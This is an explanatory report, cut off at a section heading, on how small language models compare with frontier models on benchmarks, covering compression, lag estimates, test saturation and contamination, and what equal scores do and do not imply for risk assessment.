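# Small AI Models, Narrowing Benchmark Gaps and Risk Assessment

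## What small models are and how scores become risk judgements

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, mostly run in data centres. A small model runs on one consumer device or one graphics card, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. Researchers define "small" differently. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, includes models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Small models now reach scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) that only frontier models reached some months earlier. This delay is called the lag.

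On 14 August 2026 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. In Qwen's published results, it scores 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software, compared with 53.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier frontier model from the American company Anthropic. Qwen corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark and ran its own models on the corrected version, but took the Opus figure from the official report, so the two scores probably come from slightly different tests. In the same table, Opus scores higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines (40.0 against 30.8), and on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line (78.2 against 73.0).

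Outside testers also rated the model highly. The firm Artificial Analysis gave it 52 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the same score, and that two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters scored only one point higher. Does a model that runs on a desktop computer and matches these models on tests also match them in how much it could help someone planning a cyberattack, in finishing long tasks, and in behaving safely when someone tries to trick it?

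### Size, memory and compression

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that size, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes (GB) of memory just to store its parameters. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so the model doesn't fit.

Quantization means storing the parameters with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the same 30 billion parameters need about 15 GB and now fit with room to spare. Real files are somewhat larger because most methods keep some parts of the model at higher precision. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), from PrismML, a company that compresses other developers' models, puts a 27-billion-parameter model at 54 GB in 16 bits and 18 GB in a good 4-bit build. The company's own versions are much smaller. One allows each parameter only the values −1, 0 and +1, apart from a scaling factor that a group of parameters shares,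 and takes 5.9 GB. Another allows only −1 and +1, takes 3.9 GB and runs on a phone. Storing parameters with fewer bits discards information, and nobody can calculate from the file sizes which abilities the model loses as a result.

Pruning removes parameters, or whole parts, from a trained model. If a developer cuts a third of a 30-billion-parameter model, 20 billion parameters remain and the 16-bit version shrinks from 60 GB to 40 GB. Developers usually train the pruned model further to recover lost performance.

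In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student has its own parameters and may start out as another company's model. At 16 bits per parameter, a teacher with 750 billion parameters takes up 1,500 GB, and a student with 30 billion takes up 60 GB. Scores that the research institute Epoch AI published in August 2025 show how much distillation can improve a model's results. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained it on outputs of its own, far larger R1 model. Qwen's general-purpose model of the same size scored 47%.

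A compressed model is one made from a larger model by one or more of these methods. Developers train other small models at their final size from the start, often without disclosing whether the training data included a stronger model's outputs.

Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each word they produce, so "size" can mean either the active count or the total. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. The active count determines how much computation each word takes. The total determines how much memory the model needs, because the program has to keep every parameter available. Even at 4 bits per parameter, this model needs about 200 GB, which is too much for a typical laptop. Alibaba Cloud reports that the later Qwen3.6-27B, which has far fewer parameters but uses all of them for every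 word, beat it on every major coding benchmark, though only by 77.2 to 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Three comparisons that often get mixed up

Discussions of "the gap" mix three different comparisons: small models with large ones, open-weight models with closed ones, and compressed models with their originals.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, and many are very large. Two days before the 27-billion-parameter model came out, Qwen released an open-weight relative with 2.4 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1,200 GB even at 4 bits. Much of the evidence on gaps concerns models like that. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber security. The models it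 names are GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Models from the same two lines, with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, scored one point above Qwen3.8-27B in Willison's comparison. The four-month lag in general ability listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* likewise describes the most capable open-weight models of any size. These figures help estimate when an organisation with a rack of servers can run a capability on its own hardware, but they are of little use for estimating when a person with one graphics card can.

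Comparing the scores of a small model and a large one doesn't isolate the effect of size. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, differ in developer, training data, training methods and date as well as (presumably) in size.

Measuring the effect of compression requires comparing the compressed model with the original. In November 2026, PrismML released a 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B, described in *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*. The relevant comparison is with full-precision Qwen3.8-27B, not Opus. People often skip this step. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a history of the best models a MacBook could run at successive dates, selects models that fit in the laptop's memory after quantization to about 4 bits or fewer, but takes its scores from the full-precision versions that companies host on servers. The history discloses this, but it includes no tests of the compressed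 models that a reader would download.

### From equal scores to equal risk

The argument from scores to danger usually stays implicit. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The small model and the frontier model have equal benchmark scores.
2. Hence they have equal general ability.
3. Hence they have equal dangerous capabilities.
4. Hence they pose equal risk.

Each "hence" can fail, and for different reasons.

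A score can overstate a model's ability because of contamination, which means that the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Another cause is benchmark overfitting, in which developers tune a model to a particular test until its gains no longer carry over to new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks, so the real lag of these models may be longer than the measured lag. Puri, whose paper argues that small models are dangerous, also concedes the point about overfitting.

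Even an honest score depends on which tests go into it. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna were tied at 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, but after the company changed the tests, its *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* lists Luna at 37 and Qwen at 34. Qwen's score fell only because the new tests are harder; the model is the same. The three-point gap is modest, but it shows that the tie was partly a result of which tests were chosen. Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model does, and two models with the same score may have used very different amounts of computation. On the new version of the index, Qwen scores 34 at its highest reasoning setting, 26 at its lowest and 20 with reasoning switched off. At the highest setting, each task costs $0.82, compared with $0.18 for Luna at its own maximum.

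An average score can also leave out what matters most in use. Long-horizon tasks require many dependent steps with little or no human help, and an early error can spoil everything after it. Robustness means maintaining performance and safe behaviour when inputs are unusual, reworded or hostile. Two models with similar scores on ordinary questions could differ widely in robustness or in how well they handle long-horizon tasks.

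Even when two models are equally able in general, their dangerous capabilities have to be measured separately, because general ability is an average over skills and an attacker needs particular ones. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above a model that the testers put on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Yet AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The comparison is imperfect, since the strongest American models in the cyber tests may also have been ahead of Opus 4.8 in general ability, but it gives reason to doubt that the general index can substitute for a cyber test.

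General benchmark scores can also understate a small model's capabilities. Puri cites experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which models as small as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. Estimates of their persuasiveness based on general benchmark scores would probably have been too low.

### What dangerous-capability evaluations measure

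A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes these tests from ordinary benchmarks by what evaluators must specify. Evaluators name a harmful outcome and an actor, work out what that actor already has, and ask which obstacles the model removes and which remain. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but the actor would still need centrifuges. An answer that is useless to a novice without a laboratory could save a trained expert months of work.

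An evaluation's result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability with tools, better prompts, extra training or repeated attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Elicitation should be thorough for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it and try as often as they like. The results Qwen published with Qwen3.8-27B cover coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but include no dangerous-capability evaluation.

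### Why access changes the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Two models with identical dangerous capabilities can therefore carry different risks, because the probability of harm depends on who can get hold of each model and whether anyone monitors how they use it.

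A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close a user's account and repair a fault for all users at once. It can do none of this with parameters that others have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says there is "no undo button". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the margin of safety for open-weight models has to be set differently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that assessment before release matters more as a result. Defences built into the parameters might help, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes reliable techniques for open models as less well studied than those for closed ones.

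Misuse of an open model is harder to notice when the model is also small. Someone who wants to run a model with 1.7 trillion parameters will probably have to rent servers, and the firm that rents them out has a chance of noticing misuse. A 27-billion-parameter model can run on a home computer without involving such a firm. Puri expects enforcement on hosted services to push attackers toward models they can run themselves, and mentions that OpenAI had already shut down accounts that used its models for cyberattacks.

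Access can also lower the estimate. The International AI Safety Report defines marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If equally capable models have been available for download for months, another one may add very little. Defenders can also use open models, and outside researchers can examine them in ways that a closed service doesn't allow.

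### Two opposite errors

The first error is to overrate a small model because its scores are high. A regulator who blocked Qwen3.8-27B because it beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro would deprive companies and researchers of a useful tool over a danger that nobody had measured. A firm might make the same error by replacing a frontier model with Qwen3.8-27B in a job of several hundred steps, then finding out later that the small model loses track of the task halfway through.

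Underrating small models because of their size also distorts decisions about which models to test. Some rules select models for scrutiny based on the computing power used to train them, so a small model can fall below the threshold regardless of its capabilities. Puri estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, voice-cloning and similar campaigns using models under 30 billion parameters, and found that consumer-grade hardware would provide enough for nearly all of them. But Puri grants that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough to carry out these campaigns, and testing them is the way to find out.

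Equal scores can also lead people to underrate risk. A developer may justify lighter testing of a new model by comparing it with a reference model, which is one that has already been assessed. If the two score the same on general benchmarks but the new one is better at finding software flaws, the comparison misses the difference that matters. A regulator can later allow a model it held back by mistake, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a reason to test before release, but it doesn't justify treating every high-scoring small model as dangerous, because small models appear constantly and the losses from blocking them would recur with each one.

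## What trends in benchmark scores show about the gap

Claims that small or open models are catching up usually include an estimate of their lag in months. Researchers divide a test's scores into levels, such as every five percentage points, and measure the time between the first frontier model passing each level and the first model from the other group doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several levels on several tests. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed the same levels when it was released on 20 January 2025, so each level counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

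That lag can be dated to when the open model caught up or to when the frontier model was released. Researchers who assign it to January 2025 use the catch-up date, so the 4.3 months is the age of the frontier performance that the best open model had just matched. Many readers would rather know how long open models will take to match today's best model, but nobody can measure that yet. Using the frontier model's release date would also bias the trend, because a model released three months ago can have a recorded lag of at most three months, so the newest gaps would always look short.

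The lag also grows between releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Its parameters became public on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. A lag averaged over several months therefore tends to be longer than one measured only on release days, even with the same models and test.

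### Estimates since 2025

The table lists the main estimates of general ability. Several use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI merges scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) combines its own test results in a similar way.

| Date | Source | Models compared with the frontier | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Models that fit one gaming card | Four separate measures | 6 to 12 months |
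| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of any size | ECI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of any size | ECI | 4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Only the August 2025 estimate is about small models. Epoch AI first calculated the largest model that fits on the best gaming graphics card at 4 bits per parameter, which was 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the later RTX 5090. It then fitted one line to the scores of the best models under that limit and another to the frontier scores, and measured the distance between the lines in months. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam), 7.4 on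 GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, where users vote on which of two answers they prefer. LM Arena has the longest lag and is the only one of the four without a fixed set of questions. This fits Epoch AI's warning about small models tuned to particular benchmarks, though votes also depend on taste.

This estimate is a little optimistic about hardware. A model needs memory for the text it is working on as well as for its parameters, and Epoch AI allowed for about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can average 20,000. At that length, by Epoch AI's memory figures, the RTX 5090 would hold a model of roughly 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. The highest-scoring small models of summer 2025 had 31 and 32 billion parameters, so they would not fit without further memory savings. Epoch AI also took most scores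 from other testers and didn't run the 4-bit versions itself.

Epoch AI's list of its work on open models, which runs to late October 2026, contains no newer estimate for consumer hardware. But Epoch AI's September 2026 table of ECI scores allows a rough estimate of the lag. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model released in April 2026, scored 145.0. The first frontier model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag is 12 months. Google's Gemma 4 31B, also released in April 2026, scored 142.4. OpenAI's o1 had passed that score more than 15 months earlier.

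These lag estimates are imprecise. The margin of error on the Qwen score alone is consistent with a lag of 8 to 16 months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from August 2025, is about 8 months behind on the same table, but would be almost 11 months behind if its score were 0.2 points lower. The figures suggest that small models lag by well over the three or four months measured for the best open-weight models, but they don't establish that small models have fallen further back since 2025. The table also stops a day before the release of Qwen3.8-27B, which may have done better.

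Even for open-weight models, four months is a generous estimate of the lag, and six or seven months looks like a fairer summary of Epoch AI's data. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest frontier model that was not significantly better. It randomly resampled its benchmark data many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Under such a rule, the less precisely the weaker model has been measured, the easier it is to count the two as level. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

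The measured gap depends at least as much on the choice of index as on the matching rule. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a model 3.4 months older on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the same model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On Epoch AI's table the lag is seven months. Comparing last year's figure from one index with this year's figure from another could easily produce a false trend.

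### Public and private tests

The best open models are consistently further behind on private tests than on public ones, whose questions anyone can download. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, based on about 110 lag measurements, found them 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets have no test in common, so the shared trend is probably real. Including only Chinese open models changed the results little for the period since July 2024.

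A plausible reason for the difference is that open-model developers train more heavily on material resembling public tests. But some weaknesses in the comparison would make the private gap look larger than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the questions, and a faulty installation there can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Several of the "private" tests also aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and some questions from the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles passed through the servers of companies whose models were being tested. Both leaks could have raised closed models' scores, making open models appear further behind.

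Scores for four of the nine public tests come largely from developers or outside submissions, under varying conditions. Much of the data from 2023 and 2024 is of this kind. Suitable tests are also scarce, because few combine private questions, uniform conditions and results for all the important models. When a test lacked results for an important model, the researchers had to judge whether that model would have been the first to pass a given score level. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to include more data. Many benchmarks also test more closed models than open ones, which may have given closed models more chances at a lucky early score.

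Private and public tests also differ in content, which complicates the comparison. When the researchers sorted the benchmarks by subject, the gap was largest on reasoning tests, but all three of those tests were private. Open models might do worse on them because the questions are secret or because the models are weaker at that kind of reasoning. Separating the two explanations would require public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

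CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro compares results from two selections of benchmarks for the same model. The model was about level with frontier models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier, on the benchmarks CAISI had chosen before seeing the results. It scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test that requires rewriting a command-line program in another programming language, where it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI later found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on GPQA-Diamond but scored 42% against 80% on PortBench.

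The newsletter Interconnects objects that a handful of tests, including PortBench, have a huge effect on CAISI's overall score. This is a fair criticism of the single eight-month figure. Without those tests, though, the selection would consist largely of tests on which all the leading models score above 90%, which make almost any two good models look alike.

### How a saturated test shrinks the gap

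A test is saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. A simple formula, which CAISI also uses to combine its results, shows why this hides differences. It treats a model as having an ability and a question as having a difficulty, both on the same scale:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The score is the model's chance of answering correctly, and exp is the exponential function. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has a 50% chance. As ability rises further, the chance climbs steeply at first and then flattens out just below 100%. Take a small model with ability 3 and a frontier model with ability 5:

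| Questions | Small model (ability 3) | Frontier model (ability 5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 0) | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Hard (difficulty 4) | 27% | 73% | 46 points |

The models are the same in both rows, and the frontier model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 7.4 times as high in each. The gap would be 8 points on a test where nine out of ten questions are easy, and 25 points on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions. A developer can report near-parity with accurate scores by choosing older tests.

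Saturation can also make a constant lag look like a closing gap. Suppose both models gain two units of ability a year and the small one is always exactly 12 months behind. On questions of difficulty 0, the small model might start at 27% and the other at 73%. A year later they score 73% and 95%, and a year after that 95% and 99%. The gap has fallen from 46 points to 22 and then to 4, but the small model is still 12 months behind. On a new test with questions of difficulty 4, the gap would be 46 points again.

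*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and finds that a gap opens at the start of each era and then closes. The paper attributes this to a leading company making an advance and others working out how to copy it. That surely happens, but the change of benchmarks probably contributes too, because a switch to harder tests would reopen the gap even if nobody had made an advance.

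Cloutier and colleagues also report that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. Open models needed 8.5 months to match o1 on the chosen tests in the second era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the third. Three eras are not many for a trend, and the result depends on which model opens an era. If the third era opened with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, the catch-up time would be six months. This finding and the comparison of 17 benchmarks, in which the gap has grown since early 2025, can both be true, because Cloutier and colleagues measure the time taken to match the first model of an era, and the leading models keep improving after that. Still, the other measurements since early 2025 don't show open models steadily closing in on the frontier, and anyone who says they are has to explain why.

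Measuring lags in months removes part of the saturation problem. In the invented example, the lag stays at 12 months throughout. But near the top of a test, the date a model passes a level depends on chance. One of the mathematics tests that CAISI used has 58 problems, so a difference of four points is about two problems. Just using a prompt from Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. And when frontier models score 99%, they have no higher levels left to pass, so the test can't show new gaps opening, though it can still show old ones close.

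Saturation doesn't account for everything, because a small difference between scores near 100% can be a large difference in the odds of solving a problem. On the 58-problem test, GPT-5.5 scored 98.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 95.7%, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 3.4 times as high. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, CAISI measured 79% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for DeepSeek, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 4.4 times as high. The 3-point and 33-point gaps therefore correspond to similar differences in ability, though a test of 58 problems is limited evidence for this.

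### Why some of the progress is real

Small models have improved a great deal at constant size, and on tests where they were nowhere near the ceiling. In the data Epoch AI collected, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 30% on GPQA-Diamond in April 2024. Thirteen months later, a Qwen model of the same size scored 61% after DeepSeek had trained it on outputs of R1. Overfitting may have contributed, but it would have to be extreme to explain a doubling. On a laptop with 128 GB of memory, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best open model scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 46 two years later. (The history turns this into a "doubling of intelligence" every 10.7 months, which means little, since nothing suggests that a model with 20 index points is twice as intelligent as one with 10.)

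Distillation and training models to reason at length are two of the causes. Another is that developers now train small models on far more data. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold each year since 2022, and that recent models use 20 times more than a well-known 2022 study recommended for getting the best model out of a fixed training budget. The extra training is expensive, but the developer pays for it once, and everyone who runs the model benefits from its small size. Consumer graphics cards have also improved, which shortens the lag by letting people run larger models at home but doesn't make models of a given size better.

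Estimates of how quickly training is becoming more efficient vary widely. For the years up to 2023, researchers estimated that the computing power needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year, counting only the first and longest stage of training. A calculation for 2023 to 2025 that included the later stages gave a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The second estimate depends heavily on the score level, ranging from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and includes gains from benchmark tuning. Even heavily discounted, it would be higher than threefold.

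Evidence from ordinary use shows the same trend. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared more than 20 local models with frontier models on a million real user queries and found that the share local models could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. The study counts models with fewer than 20 billion active parameters as local, so some may have a large total parameter count. All the queries were single questions without follow-ups. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), which argues for AI agents on personal devices, cites a 4-billion-parameter model that performs comparably to the 671-billion-parameter R1 at searching for information. It also concedes that a substantial gap remains in open-ended scientific reasoning, programming from vague instructions and tasks that need deep knowledge of the world.

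*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model of how small models can improve this quickly without overtaking larger ones. An investment i buys an amount of computing power b = f(i), which yields a performance p = g(b), so p = g(f(i)). Cheaper chips raise f over time, and better training methods raise g. As a result, the investment needed for a fixed performance falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance from a fixed investment also rises, which they call the performance effect.

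Both effects come from the same improvements. When a capability requires a certain level of performance, the largest investor reaches that level first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor is well past it, having benefited from the same improvements. Leaders also keep spending more. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. An old capability can therefore become cheap and widespread while the leaders' advantage stays the same or grows.

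Tasks with a performance ceiling are the exception. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further investment brings almost no benefit, so latecomers catch up. Many everyday uses of language models may be approaching such a ceiling. That would explain why small models do so well on ordinary queries and less well on PortBench, and it would mean that small models really do match large ones in those uses, rather than only appearing to because of how the test is designed.

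In its basic form, the model assumes that people can use only AI systems they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that publishing a system's parameters lets others use it too, and small systems are easier for them to run than large ones. Alibaba pays to train Qwen3.8-27B, for example, and anyone with a suitable graphics card can then run it for little more than the cost of electricity. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of large investors and spread later, and they see the interval as time for governments and companies to prepare defences.

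### What the trends leave out

Extrapolating these trends is risky. Epoch AI found that the best small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, while frontier models were gaining 80. The best small model was 79 points behind GPT-5 in August 2025, so if both rates held, a model that runs on a gaming graphics card would match the frontier's score by the middle of 2027. LM Arena scores are based on users' votes, so this may happen if people stop noticing the difference between two good answers. Equal scores would not establish that the models were equally good at designing an experiment.

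The frontier in these comparisons also includes only public models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI gives this as a reason its own figure may be too low. This matters little for assessing what the public can obtain, but it matters more for estimating how long a company has had to study a dangerous capability before others obtain it.

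A lag in months is also a poor guide to the gap in ability. In December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on Raschka's measure, scoring 337 against 368 for the best public model. How much those 31 points matter depends on the task. Progress at the frontier has also sped up. Epoch AI measured a rise of 6 ECI points a year for models that don't reason at length and 14 a year for reasoning models since September 2024. A constant six-month lag would have meant a 3-point gap at the old pace and means a 7-point gap at the new one.

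Most of the tests behind the indices are short, and testers usually run the longer ones in a simple standard setup. Interconnects criticises both CAISI and Epoch AI for this, because people train and use coding models with specialised software around them. Better software could help small models more than large ones, or the reverse, but the published trends don't compare the two. Averages can also hide a large weakness, which is why a researcher on the open Olmo models argues in Interconnects against averaging benchmark scores at all. For example, Raschka's general measure put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind the frontier at its release and doesn't show the model's weakness on offensive cyber tasks.

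## Tests with unseen or rewritten questions

Researchers can check whether a high score reflects ability by asking the model questions it cannot have seen. They write new questions that match a well-known test in style and difficulty, or alter the old ones, for example by changing the names and numbers. They then compare the model's scores on the two sets, so a model that gets 85% on the old questions and 77% on the new ones has dropped eight percentage points.

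A model's score can drop on new questions for several reasons. The model may have memorised answers because its training data contained the old questions. Its training may also have been narrow. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a model that has seen 10,000 school maths questions of one kind and can answer the next by completing a familiar pattern, while a model that has seen only three might have to reason. The new questions may also simply be harder, in which case the drop is no reason to doubt the old score. Chance matters too on a short test. If a model scores 85% on 100 questions, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points.

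Researchers use extra checks to separate these causes. They test whether the new questions are harder by giving both sets to people, or to models trained before the old test came out. They look for memorisation by showing a model the start of a test question to see whether it can write the rest, or by measuring how much probability it assigns to the exact wording. Narrow training is the hardest to prove, because it can happen even when the training data contains no test questions. Researchers mostly infer it when the other explanations don't fit.

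### The early studies of school arithmetic

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on it with their scores on GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems. People wrote these without help from a language model, and the researchers matched the number of steps per solution and the size of the answers to the original. Fourteen people who hadn't written any of the problems solved an average of 4.1 old ones and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models trained on data from before 2021 also did about equally well on both sets. The new test was therefore no harder, so a large drop in a model's score on it probably reflects the model rather than the difficulty of the problems.

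The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems. The drops were more closely related to a model's developer than to its size. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse, whatever their size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same tendency more weakly. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse, which suggests that their developers had tuned them for the ranking. The scores of the frontier models of the time, such as GPT-4 and the Claude and Gemini models, dropped little or not at all.

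Within Mistral's family, only the largest model, Mistral Large, showed no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned only that model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test. If they are right, the same leak can inflate a weak model's score more than a strong one's, because the strong model would have got most of the questions right anyway.

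Overfitted models could still solve new problems. Phi-2's score dropped 6 points, but it solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Dismissing Phi-2's score as memorised would have badly underrated the model.

Memorisation explained only part of the drops. Scores tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of GSM8K, but the correlation was modest (0.36). Math-Shepherd, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, was among the most overfitted even though it assigned that wording a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a second model to reward good reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that those rewards leaked information about the correct GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

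Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with two more conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one question with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Models as different as Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini wrongly subtracted those five from the total. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

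| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Change | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46 | 40.1 | −5.9 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | −7.9 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92 | 88.3 | −3.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85 | 80.7 | −4.3 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3 small | 89 | 83.7 | −5.3 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Phi-3 medium | 89 | 82.5 | −6.5 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
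| Llama 3 8B | 74 | 74.6 | +0.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 91.7 | −3.3 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | −0.1 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | +1.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |

Model size is again a poor predictor of how much scores drop when the names and numbers in questions are changed. The drop grows with size among the Phi-3 models, but among the Gemma 2 models it is largest for the middle-sized one. Llama 3 8B's score doesn't drop at all.

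The evidence for these drops is also weaker than it looks, because each original score rests on only 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops statistically significant, but Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that they had used the wrong test. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under the test their critics prefer. The rewritten questions also have slightly more three-digit answers, though the two models tested made almost no mistakes when adding numbers of that size.

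Extra conditions make a question harder for anyone, so the lower scores in the last two columns aren't evidence of memorisation. But they show that models with similar scores on a familiar test can differ widely when its questions are changed. Gemma 2 27B and o1-mini were one point apart on the 100 original questions and five points apart on all of GSM8K. The gap was 26 points when the questions had two more conditions and 36 points when they included an irrelevant remark.

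### Qwen models and MATH-500

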